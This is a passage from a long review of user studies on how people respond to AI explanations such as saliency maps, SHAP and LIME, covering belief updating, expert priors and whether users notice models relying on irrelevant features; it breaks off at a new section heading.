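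The preferred maps did not improve participants' judgements. Participants judged 72% of answers correctly with people's highlights, 79% with no explanation and 81% with integrated gradients, the method they found least helpful. These differences could easily be due to chance. Among everyone who saw an explanation, those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.38), partly because half the answers were wrong, so being suspicious helped. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones.

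An explanation can also influence the beliefs that people judge it against. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of people who judged news articles with help from a GPT model, 35% of participants' comments agreed with the AI's reasoning and only 8% strongly disagreed. The paper suggests that the explanations shaped how people understood the task. If so, a reader may sincerely report that an explanation matches her view even though she got that view from the explanation.

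### Learning more from explanations that agree

To separate these possibilities, researchers have to measure people's beliefs both before and after they see the explanation. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) did this in two experiments.

In one of them, 607 laypeople played an investment game. The player has 10 units of money and sees ten characteristics of a borrower, such as his patience and competitiveness. She can keep the money or invest it, in which case she ends with 20 units if the borrower repays her and nothing if he doesn't. Each participant made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then decided again, alone, about the first ten borrowers. One group also saw LIME scores for each characteristic during the AI stage. Bauer and colleagues estimated from people's decisions how much weight they gave each characteristic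 before and after that stage.

LIME showed that competitiveness counted strongly against repayment and patience strongly in favour, roughly as participants already thought. After the explanations disappeared, participants gave competitiveness 149% more weight than at the start, and patience 59% more. They had originally relied most on agreeableness, which according to LIME hardly mattered. They gave it 45% less weight while they could see the explanations, but went back to relying on it afterwards. Predictions without explanations produced no significant lasting change.

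People made worse decisions because of what they learned from the explanations. In the last stage, they made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for people who had seen only predictions. Those who had seen explanations had become too wary of the most competitive borrowers, who repaid about as often as the others (77.4% against 79.8%).

Another possible explanation for this result is that people find it easier to learn that something matters than that it doesn't. LIME gave competitiveness and patience large scores and agreeableness a tiny one. The second experiment avoids this problem because it measured people's beliefs directly and compared explanations by whether they agreed with those beliefs.

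In the study, 153 German real-estate professionals with an average of 14 years in the industry used sliders to estimate how many euros per square metre the city, a balcony and the district's share of Green voters would each add to or take off an apartment's asking price. They then priced eight apartments with no help, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and SHAP values in euros, and set the sliders again. Their beliefs moved by an average of 166 euros without help, 165 euros after predictions alone and 299 euros after predictions with SHAP values.

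Bauer and colleagues treated the final belief as a mixture of the original belief and the explanation:

final belief = a × original belief + b × SHAP value

The number b measures how strongly the explanation influences the belief. An explanation counted as agreeing with a belief if the two had the same sign. A SHAP value of 500 would therefore confirm an expert's belief that a balcony added 200 euros, even though it implied that her estimate was 300 euros too low.

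| Experts' original beliefs | b when the explanation disagreed | b when it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

If a SHAP value was 100 euros higher, an expert's final belief was about 47 euros higher when the value agreed in sign with their prior belief and 30 euros higher when it disagreed. Bauer and colleagues describe this as learning about 50% more from agreement. The other rows suggest that confident and unconfident experts learned equally from explanations that agreed with them, but that confident experts largely resisted those that disagreed. However, the asymmetry between learning from agreement and disagreement differs between the two groups by only about 1.6 standard errors, so the role of confidence is less certain than the overall asymmetry.

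People respond to each other in a similar way. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites an experiment in which people could change a bet on their own judgement after seeing a partner's. Agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered it.

The professionals also extended what they had learned to a city where it did not apply. The SHAP values showed that a high share of Green voters was associated with higher prices in Frankfurt and Cologne. At the end, each expert priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different housing market that was not in the AI's training data. If the district had few Green voters, experts who had seen explanations priced the apartment at 3,140 euros per square metre on average, against 5,141 euros for those who had seen only predictions. If it had many, the averages were 6,092 and 4,600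 euros, though this difference is less certain. The experts had formed a general belief about housing from explanations of how one model used data from other cities. Their estimates for Chemnitz were not significantly less accurate as a result.

Not every experiment finds that people favour the parts of an explanation that suit them. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested explanations that combined evidence from a news item's content with evidence from its social context. The researchers found no strong evidence that, when the two conflicted, readers picked the part they liked and became more attached to their first opinion. Readers mostly kept their first decision whichever explanation they saw, which shows a general reluctance to change their minds rather than selective learning.

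### Looking closely only when the AI disagrees

Beliefs can also determine whether people read an explanation at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to study trust but found that many participants had barely looked at the explanations. They reanalysed the data to find out why.

The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using data such as grades and debts. In each of 15 cases, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text showing which facts had influenced the suggestion.

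When the AI agreed with participants, they took 54% as long to make their final choice as when it disagreed. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation asking participants to choose the wrong answer to prove that they were paying attention. Of the participants shown this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The case was the easiest in the set, and the AI had agreed with all of them.

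Agreement saved about as much time for people who had no explanation to read, so much of the saving probably came from not having to reconsider the choice. The hidden instruction never appeared in a case of disagreement, so nobody knows how many people would have found it there. The analysis was exploratory, but it gives a plausible account of when people read explanations, which an eye-tracking experiment could test.

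When the AI disagreed, participants switched to its answer 43% of the time. Texts and bar charts held people's attention longest and persuaded them most, but longer attention did not always mean better checking. Participants with no experience of AI who read a text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. For participants with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%.

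If people do read explanations mainly when they disagree with the output, they will miss many shortcuts. A classifier that relies on snow to recognise huskies usually gets the answer right, so a reader who also sees a husky has no reason to study the heatmap, even though it may be the only sign that anything is wrong. Instructions might help. The 2018 review of cognitive biases cites an experiment in which people told to look for evidence on both sides of a question showed less of a related bias (27.5%, compared with 50% in the control group).

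### When an explanation contradicts a strong belief

Attention to disagreement can also do harm. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a field experiment at a European public employment service, where counsellors judge whether each newly unemployed person is likely to be out of work for a year or more. Between October 2019 and June 2020, an algorithm gave 156 counsellors a risk rating of low, medium or high, which they could accept or change. Counsellors at three job centres saw only the rating and a score, while those at three others also saw six features that SHAP had identified as important. The researchers later checked who had found work.

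Wan and colleagues inferred the counsellors' beliefs from how those who saw no explanations changed the algorithm's risk ratings. These counsellors tended to lower the rating for people with a college education, while the algorithm tended to raise it. So when SHAP listed college education as a reason for a high rating, it contradicted what the counsellors appeared to believe.

Among 5,728 high ratings, explanations reduced the accuracy of the counsellors' final decisions by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not on the list, and by a further 10.4 points when it was. Most of the further loss came from cases where the counsellor overruled the algorithm. Wan and colleagues think the list drew attention to the disputed feature and away from other facts about the candidate. A counsellor who saw "college education" given as a reason for high risk could have concluded that the algorithm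 made no sense, and stopped considering the candidate's age or how her last job had ended.

Nobody measured where the counsellors looked, so this account remains a hypothesis. The counsellors' belief was also inferred for the group as a whole. With only three centres on each side, some of the difference may come from the centres. But the experiment used real cases with real outcomes, which is rare in this field.

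The effect on confidence was harder to predict. Wan and others had proposed in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) that counsellors would be more confident when the features listed by SHAP overlapped with the causes they believed in. In their example, an employer compares two applicants with the same predicted performance. The explanation attributes one prediction to a PhD and the other to an online certificate, and the employer, who believes PhDs improve performance, is more confident about the first. In the job centres, though, seeing the disputed feature made counsellors more confident when they kept the algorithm's rating and less confident when they changed it. Perhaps some counsellors treated the contradiction as new information and others treated it as a disagreement.

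The estate professionals learned less from explanations that contradicted them, yet Spillner's participants spent longer on cases of disagreement, and the counsellors seem to have readily noticed the disputed feature. These results are compatible if people notice a contradiction but learn little from it because they focus on deciding why the model is wrong.

### Whether first impressions last

Users also form beliefs about a model while they work with it, and their first impressions might affect how they judge it later. This matters for explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct a model's explanations and developers use the corrections to retrain it. A user might tell an X-ray classifier to ignore part of the scan, for example. If early errors made users too suspicious, or early successes made them too trusting, their corrections would be unreliable.

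Mahsan Nourani and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who saw an AI succeed early relied on it too much, while those who saw it fail early underestimated it. Their participants could not correct the AI, however, and Donald Honeycutt and colleagues found no effect of order on trust in an earlier experiment where participants could.

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, tested this with 713 people. Participants saw 40 blurred photographs, each containing a face, with a box showing where a supposed classifier had found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. In the first experiment, 60% of the boxes were correct overall for every participant. The share rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third.

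First impressions had little effect. In all three groups, participants' final boxes covered an average of 75% or 76% of the true face area, and the groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically. The one clear difference appeared on difficult photographs where the model's box was misplaced. Participants who had seen most of the errors early were slightly less willing to follow the model on these photographs, and their final boxes overlapped with the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups.

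The second experiment spread the errors over two sessions, and the researchers told participants that the model had been updated in between. The model's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, and the second session was the same for everyone. Order had no effect on agreement with the model or on reported trust in the second session, and only a tiny effect on the quality of corrections. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear of an update.

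This is good news for the method, but the participants had an easy task. Anyone can find a face, even a blurred one, so they could check each box directly and had little need for a general opinion of the model. People correcting heatmaps of lung scans can't check them as easily and may rely on their first impressions more often.

### Doctors, students and butterflies

A doctor's knowledge of anatomy is a much stronger prior belief than an impression formed in a few minutes. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) studied how such knowledge affects trust by asking 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to recommend or reject image classifiers based on the classifiers' explanations.

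Each explanation included a highlighted region, which either matched expert knowledge or did not, and an "F-score" for faithfulness, which was close to either 0 or 1. The score was the share of slightly altered images for which the simple model behind the explanation gave the same or nearly the same output as the classifier. The researchers invented the classifiers, regions and scores, so they could pair either kind of region with a high or low score. They told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate.

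Participants did three tasks. In one, they told pneumonia from a collapsed lung on X-rays, which doctors can do and most students can't. In another, they told male from female monarch butterflies, and the researchers taught only the students how, so the doctors were the laypeople. In the third, everybody learned to tell monarchs from a similar species. Answers ran from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend), and the table shows how much trust rose when one part of the explanation improved.

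| Rise in trust | Doctors, X-rays | Students, X-rays | Taught students, butterflies | Untaught doctors, butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right region instead of wrong, high F-score | 1.81 | 0.23 | 1.50 | −0.10 |
| Right region instead of wrong, low F-score | 1.11 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| High F-score instead of low, right region | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| High F-score instead of low, wrong region | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

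Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on an explanation's faithfulness, while experts base theirs on whether it agrees with what they know. The claim about experts is well supported. Participants who knew the subject responded strongly to the highlighted region, and all of these effects were statistically significant. One doctor's criterion was "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy".

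The claim about laypeople rests on a single significant result, the 0.80 for untaught doctors looking at butterflies. Students looking at X-rays hardly responded to either part of the explanation, although one reported using the F-score for the lungs "because I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". The doctors didn't entirely ignore faithfulness either. Their rise of 0.82 for a high F-score was larger than the students' and narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0026. The paper gives the threshold as 0.0001, but the calculation it prints, 0.05/36, comes to about 0.0014. The same doctors attended to the F-score when they knew nothing about the butterflies and mostly to the region when they knew the anatomy, so the difference evidently came from their knowledge of the subject rather than their profession.

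### Is prior knowledge a bias or evidence?

Han and colleagues describe the experts' behaviour as a cognitive bias, and write that laypeople "correctly focus" on faithfulness. But faithfulness is a merit of the explanation, not of the classifier. If a highly faithful explanation shows that a pneumonia classifier relies on a patch outside the lungs, the doctor has a good reason to reject the classifier. Somebody who recommended the classifier because of the high F-score would have misunderstood what the score measures. So the doctors were sensible to respond most strongly to the right region when the F-score was high (1.81 points).

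The row below shows their mistake. An F-score near 0 means that the explanation misdescribes the classifier, so it should hardly matter which region the explanation marks. The doctors still gave classifiers 1.11 points more when the region was right. This is less than 1.81, so they did discount the unfaithful explanations somewhat, but not nearly enough. They also gave about the same score to a classifier that demonstrably used the wrong region as to one whose explanation was worthless, when they should have scored the first lower.

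Most real heatmaps come without an F-score, so a doctor can judge them only by the region they mark. With the invented figures used earlier for diseased tissue, a heatmap that looks right is almost no evidence that the classifier uses the tissue. But a heatmap that looks wrong is twice as likely if the classifier uses something else (10% against 5%), so it lowers a 50% probability that the classifier uses the tissue to 33%. With these figures, a doctor is right to worry about odd heatmaps and take little comfort from normal ones. Agreement with her knowledge doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because an unfaithful method can also mark the lungs.

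A similar argument partly defends the estate professionals. Bauer and colleagues treat the professionals' asymmetry as a departure from Bayes' rule, since an ideal reasoner would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with what she already believed. That is true if she already knows how reliable the explanation is, but if she doesn't, a conflict with her beliefs is a reason to doubt it.

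Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert thinks a method is equally likely to be good or useless. A good method gets the direction of a feature's effect right 95% of the time, and a useless one 50%. If she is 90% sure that balconies raise prices, an explanation that matches her belief should raise her confidence in the method from 50% to 63%, and one that contradicts it should lower her confidence to 22%. If she is only 60% sure, the figures are 54% and 45%. A confident expert should therefore discount contradictions much more than an unconfident one, which is the pattern in the professionals' answers.

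The defence has limits, because the same method produced all the SHAP values that an expert saw. If she doubts the method because of what it showed about balconies, she should also trust its figure for the city less, even if she likes that figure. An expert who rejects the balcony figure but accepts the city figure is picking what suits her, and the published analysis does not separate such experts from those who distrusted the method as a whole.

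The defence also assumes that the expert's confidence is justified. Doctors have good grounds for believing that pneumonia appears in the lungs. The employment counsellors had weaker grounds for their belief about college graduates, because nobody had told them which of their past judgements had turned out right. Wan and colleagues accept that such a conflict could improve decisions where people know something that the algorithm does not, but they see no way for an organisation to tell in advance whether they do. They recommend showing counsellors where they and the algorithm have each gone wrong, which would let the counsellors find out whether their belief about graduates was true.

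## Whether people accept explanations that point at irrelevant regions

Researchers have three questions to answer about explanations that point at irrelevant regions: whether people notice the irrelevant region, whether they count it against the model, and whether they rely on the model less. Suppose a model estimates that a man in a photograph is 34, and its heatmap highlights the wall behind him. A reader may not notice that the wall is highlighted, or may notice and think no worse of the model. She may also think worse of the model but use its estimate anyway, because 34 looks about right.

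"Irrelevant" can also mean either irrelevant to the task or irrelevant to the model. The wall is irrelevant to the task because nobody's age depends on it, but it may matter to the model, which could have learned that the older people in its training photographs sat in front of darker walls. If so, the heatmap is faithful, and the reader should believe it and distrust the model. If the wall had no effect on the output, she should distrust the heatmap, and she has learned almost nothing about the model.

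### Strange heatmaps beside good predictions

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Some guessed without help, and others saw a neural network's estimate first. Several groups also saw a heatmap, with a short guide to reading it and a request to take it into account.

The estimates always came from the same network, and only the heatmaps differed. One group saw true maps, made by applying integrated gradients to that network. These mostly marked the area around the eyes and lines on the face. Another group saw maps from a second network, trained on photographs whose backgrounds the researchers had darkened or brightened according to the person's age. These "spurious" maps often marked both the face and the background. A third group saw blobs of colour that the researchers had scattered near the edge of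 the picture without using any network.

Chu and colleagues measured trust by the gap between a person's guess and the network's estimate, so their measure of trust is actually a measure of reliance. The table shows how each kind of map changed that gap compared with showing the estimate alone, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| What people saw | Mean error in years | Change in the gap, in years | Rating of the explanations, out of 7 |
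|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | – | – |
| Estimate | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | – | – |
| Estimate and true map | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) | 5.37 |
| Estimate and spurious map | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) | 5.05 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) | 4.71 |

The kind of map did not significantly affect people's errors or their reliance. On average, people also rated the random maps above the middle of the scale. Chu and colleagues conclude that even obviously faulty explanations did not significantly reduce trust in the model.

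At least some participants noticed the faults. Someone in the spurious group described the highlights as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". One person who saw random maps wrote that the network had recognised the face poorly, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Another participant gave the estimates little weight because the network seemed to rely on the wrong parts of the image.

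The ratings are a poor guide to how many others noticed. Participants had to give a single score for both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A blob of colour on a wall is easy to understand but not at all reasonable, so a score of 4 or 5 could be a compromise between a high score for one and a low score for the other. Each participant also saw only one kind of map and had no sensible one to compare it with.

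The finding about reliance also supports less than it seems to. The network's estimates were good. People shown random maps were wrong by 8.7 years on average, compared with 10.0 for people who guessed alone, so anyone who had rejected the estimates because of the maps would probably have guessed worse. The random maps also had no connection with the network, so a participant would have been right to dismiss them as a broken display and still use the estimates. The experiment can't distinguish such a participant from one who believed the network judged age from irrelevant parts of the image.

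The intervals are also consistent with a sizeable effect. The estimated gap without a map was 3.7 years, and random maps could have widened it by as much as 1.5. Chu and colleagues had designed the experiment to detect differences of about a year, so it could easily have missed one of half a year. When they looked only at photographs for which the network's estimate was poor, random maps seemed to widen the gap by 1.0 years among people's better guesses and by 1.4 among their worse ones. Neither result was significant after correction for the number of tests, but both point towards people relying less on the network when it was wrong.

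The maps contained little information that could help people guess ages. People who saw true maps without the network's estimates were off by 9.7 years on average, hardly better than people who saw only the photograph. Another group saw the estimates beside a cartoon robot called Pat, which the instructions described as an imperfect teammate. Their mean error was 8.0 years, the same as for people who saw the estimates with true maps, although they learned nothing from Pat about how the network worked.

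Chu and colleagues tested whether people followed the estimates because the instructions described how accurate the network was. They left that description out for two further groups, who saw the spurious and random maps. They expected the faulty maps to have more effect without it, but found no significant change. Both groups still saw a network that worked well, so the experiment didn't test how people respond when a strange map accompanies a failing model. A later trial with clinicians and chest X-rays examined that.

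### When people mark the model down

Students in another experiment did think less of a classifier that highlighted uninformative areas. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, asked 60 students to review 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label from a supposed classifier. The labels were 95% correct for half the students and 70% correct for the rest. A third of the students saw no explanation, a third saw red boxes around features such as ears and snouts, and a third saw boxes around uninformative areas such as trees and vague patches of fur.

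The students then looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the classifier would get each one right. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected fewer correct answers than those who had seen meaningful boxes (p < 0.01) or none (p < 0.001), although the classifier had been equally accurate for all three groups. They also gave lower estimates of its percentage accuracy than students who had seen no boxes (p < 0.05). Students who had seen meaningful boxes did not have higher expectations than those who had seen none.

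These students could hardly have missed the irrelevant regions. The researchers drew the boxes by hand, tested them on 14 people, and dropped or redrew any that too many people put in the wrong category. Every student who saw boxes also had to rate, for each photograph, how well the highlighted area explained the label. Real heatmaps are rarely so clear, and few users have to rate them one at a time. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because there were only ten students in each combination of boxes and accuracy.

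Nourani and colleagues write that the students underestimated the classifier. But they point out that a meaningless box may accurately show what a model uses. If these boxes were accurate in that way, the students had good reason to expect more failures. The classifier was imaginary, so nobody can say how well it would have done on the new photographs.

The experiment did not measure reliance. The students could tell a cat from a dog without help, so they lost nothing by doubting the classifier. The people guessing ages had to choose between an estimate that came with a strange explanation and their own rather poor guess.

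Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, found that people were similarly willing to mark a model down for irrelevant concepts. Her 33 participants looked at 60 photographs of people near railway tracks, which a simulated AI had classified as dangerous or not dangerous. Each photograph came with five snippets from other photographs, under a heading that said they were what the AI had seen. If the original showed someone walking on the tracks, the snippets might show other people walking on tracks, people doing various things on tracks, or people who wore blue jeans but were nowhere near a track. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100.

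The AI got an average of 62.8 points when the snippets matched the photograph precisely and 31.9 when they were irrelevant, the lowest average for the five kinds of snippet. It got 54.8 when the snippets kept the person's position relative to the tracks but varied the action, and 39.9 when they kept the action but varied the position. So participants cared most about position, the feature that makes a situation dangerous.

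Participants were more reliable at noticing that the tracks were missing than at noticing what had replaced them. Müller asked them to name each concept in their own words. Only 42% of the names for irrelevant snippets mentioned the clothing, umbrella or other surface feature that the snippets shared, and some participants wrote just "person" or "man". Participants may have rated the AI lower for overlooking the tracks, without realising that its judgements of danger were supposedly based on people's clothes.

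Agreement with the AI's decision affected participants' scores even more than the explanation did. Average scores ranged from 44 to 51 points when participants agreed with the decision but saw irrelevant snippets, and from 33 to 41 when they disagreed but saw precise ones. Participants were free to weigh the decision and the explanation as they liked, so this was not a mistake. But an inspector who scored a safety system in the same way could pass one that had been right by luck.

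### An irrelevant feature alongside the relevant ones

A model may also use an irrelevant feature together with relevant ones. Its explanation then includes everything the reader hopes to find, plus a feature that should worry her. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people object to the extra feature. Their 59 participants rated a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. The explanation again consisted of five other images.

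Over 128 trials, the researchers controlled which of four features the five images kept from the original: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction the person faced, the action, and the background scene. The AI has probably used a feature if all five images share it with the original, and probably ignored it if it varies. A good AI would therefore keep the first three features and vary the background, which has no bearing on danger. An instruction video warned participants that images that were too similar would cast doubt on the AI's ability to cope with other scenes.

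| Feature | Rating when all five images kept it | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rated the AI higher for keeping each of the relevant features, but not for ignoring the background. The table shows slightly higher ratings when it kept the background, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The average difference is small because most participants had little preference. Forty rated the AI about the same either way (within five points), 14 preferred it to keep the background, and five preferred the background to vary.

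When the images all showed people at the right distance from the tracks, the background made no difference to the ratings. When the distance varied, so that some images showed people near the tracks and others showed people far away, participants rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same (p = 0.010), even though this pattern suggests that the AI had learned to rely on the scenery as a shortcut. The preference was strongest when the action also stayed the same. The finding needs replicating before anyone relies on it, because the main analysis tested 31 effects and combinations of effects across five factors, and a few of these would probably look significant by chance.

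Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered the question of which features matter for danger instead of the one they were asked, and ignored the background because it doesn't matter for danger. Participants may also have wanted the AI to get at least something right. A third suggestion, which the researchers call highly speculative, is that a constant background could seem like good explaining, because people who want to point out one difference to someone else usually hold everything else constant.

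The result also has a more innocent interpretation. Nothing on the screen stated that the AI had used the background, so participants had to infer this from repetition, and they could reasonably have supposed that the dataset contained many photographs of the same place. The researchers did not ask whether anyone had noticed the repeated scenery, so the experiment can't separate people who overlooked it from people who saw it and didn't mind. Either way, the result is worrying for anyone who hopes to find shortcuts with this kind of explanation, because the background here was identical from image to image. With a real model, the images might share only a rural setting or sunny weather, which would be much harder to spot.

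Together, the two railway experiments suggest that people look for the features they consider important and object when these are missing, but seem far less inclined to object to a feature that shouldn't be there. In the 2025 experiment, the irrelevant snippets both left out important features and included irrelevant ones, so the low ratings don't show which fault participants minded.

### What people learn from misplaced highlights

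In all these studies, people could judge by looking whether a region mattered. Baer and colleagues made this difficult in an experiment with 200 people and a simulated classifier. The inputs were curves of 200 points that wandered up and down at random. The researchers added a peak or a valley 30 points long somewhere along each curve, and the classifier output A for a peak and B for a valley. The random ups and downs were about as large as the added peak or valley, so people could not easily pick out the important stretch without help.

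A heatmap highlighted 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the curve's true peak or valley, depending on the group, and any remaining highlighting fell on an uninformative part of the curve next to it. At 70%, the highlighting was only about nine points off. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the classifier's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Answers predicted correctly | Participants who named the right rule |
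|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance, but the groups with 70% and 55% overlap clearly did worse than the group with correct highlights. Nobody in those two groups predicted more than 75% of the answers. Accuracy differed little between 70% and 55% overlap, perhaps because it was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

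These participants could discover that the highlights were misplaced only by noticing during practice that they kept getting answers wrong. Some apparently sensed a problem, since 59% of people with correct highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%. Still, more than a third of the people with the worst highlights thought they understood a classifier that, as a group, they could barely predict.

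At 55% overlap, 33 of 48 people named a wrong rule instead of saying that they had none, typically one about a trend, the amount of variation or the position of the highlighting. When the highlighting shifts to one side of a peak, it covers more of the slope, so a participant who answers "the AI looks for a rising trend" may have read the heatmap correctly, even though the answer is wrong about the classifier.

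Even in the 100% group, where the highlights were correct, only 12 of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the answers named the right rule. Nine named a wrong one and two named none. The other 11 may have learned to match shapes to answers without being able to put what they learned into words. Baer and colleagues included no group without highlights, so their results can't show whether misplaced highlights are worse than none.

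In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) compared real saliency maps with uninformative ones. They recruited 1,150 people online and assigned each to one of three tasks that involved learning to predict an image classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without any explanation. Some participants saw no maps while studying, and others saw one of six kinds of real saliency map. A third group saw the uninformative maps, which marked whatever was visually striking in the photograph and did not depend on the classifier.

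In the first task, participants predicted the output of a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The researchers chose photographs on which it was wrong half the time, so a participant who just named the animal would score 50%. The second task involved two families of leaves that a layperson can't tell apart, and the third involved two similar species of fox that the classifier often confused. The table covers the uninformative maps and four of the six real methods, and gives each group's accuracy divided by that of people who saw no maps.

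| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Covering patches | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

By the last round of the husky task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. They had evidently learned from the maps that the classifier's answers depended on the background. In this sense, they accepted an explanation that pointed at an irrelevant region, and they were right to, because it helped them predict the classifier's mistakes. The participant in the text experiment who played down the red full stop did not accept the explanation in this way.

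Colin and colleagues conclude from the uninformative maps that "giving a wrong explanation is worse than giving no explanations at all", but their evidence is thin. People with uninformative maps did slightly worse than people without maps on two tasks and slightly better on the third, and the paper reports none of these differences as significant. On the fox task, almost all of the shortfall came from the last round, where accuracy was 48.5% with uninformative maps and 58.8% without maps. People with maps from Grad-CAM, a real explanation method, scored even lower in that round. Colin and colleagues think none of the maps helped with the foxes because the marked parts of the two species look too alike.

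Unlike a heatmap that highlights a wall, many of the uninformative maps probably looked sensible, because the dog is often the most striking thing in a photograph of a husky. The highlighted regions were irrelevant to the model but relevant to the task, so participants would have had little reason to object to them. The safest conclusion is that these maps did not help people predict the classifier's output, while faithful maps highlighting the background did.

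### Why the results differ

The task seems to explain much of the disagreement. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies of saliency maps and separates tasks about the AI from tasks about the image. In tasks about the AI, people predict the AI's output or look for a bias in it. In tasks about the image, they classify the image themselves with the AI's help. Saliency maps improved performance more often in tasks about the AI, especially when people had to detect a bias.

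Participants guessing ages were judging the image, so they could ignore the map, use the model's estimate and do well. People who have to predict a classifier's answers to curves have little to go on except the highlights, so misplaced ones ruin their performance. The two experiments therefore don't conflict. People can keep relying on a good model even when a bad explanation would make it impossible for them to understand it.

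Of the 47 studies in the review that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit, 30% found a harm and 70% found no effect in at least one comparison (a study could report all three). Only 53% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. Müller also left out studies with simulated explanations, which would exclude experiments like those with the cat and dog boxes, the railway snippets and the curves. Researchers who simulate explanations can control exactly where the highlights fall, so the review omits some of the cleanest tests of misplaced highlights.

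Among the studies the review does cover, Müller found that the quality of a map had surprisingly little effect on performance. In the age experiment, one of her examples, she argues that people found the task hard because they couldn't estimate an age from wrinkles, not because they didn't know where to look. Everyone can find a face, so a map that misses it does little harm. But in a quality-control experiment she cites, where people had to find a target in an image, misplaced highlights harmed performance more than any other kind of AI error. Participants did worse with them than with no highlights.

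A sensible-looking map may increase reliance even if an absurd one doesn't reduce it. Müller cites work by Maehigashi and colleagues in which well-placed, easily interpreted maps led people to agree with an AI whether it was right or wrong. In the age experiment, people also stayed slightly closer to the network's estimates with true maps, but the difference was not significant. If sensible maps do increase reliance, researchers who test only whether bad maps lower trust will miss that effect.

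The studies also differed in what they asked people to do. Nourani's students graded every box as they went along, then gave their opinion of the classifier. Chu's participants were told in general terms to consider the maps, and rated them once at the end. Grading each explanation draws attention to where it points. The students could also express a low opinion of a classifier without losing anything, whereas age guessers who ignored a useful estimate would have guessed less accurately. It is therefore unsurprising that irrelevant regions affected the students' opinions more clearly than the age guessers' behaviour.

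People who are asked directly what a model used can also get it wrong. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced the method of testing for concepts such as stripes, reports an experiment in which participants saw images, some with captions on them, and judged whether a classifier had relied on the picture or the caption. According to Müller's review, participants could not always tell from saliency maps. The review covers several studies, including this one, that compared ordinary saliency maps with explanations that add information about concepts, such as a score for how much each concept mattered. The added information helped people in all of them.

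## Whether clinicians and developers catch a model that relies on the wrong thing

The people who guessed ages kept following a neural network whose heatmaps marked the wall, but this did them little harm because its estimates were good. Clinicians using a failing model, or developers deciding whether to release one, have much more to lose, though their training should help them recognise a fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that US regulators have called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. That policy assumes that clinicians will stop relying on a model when they see a bad explanation.

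### A pneumonia model that detected age

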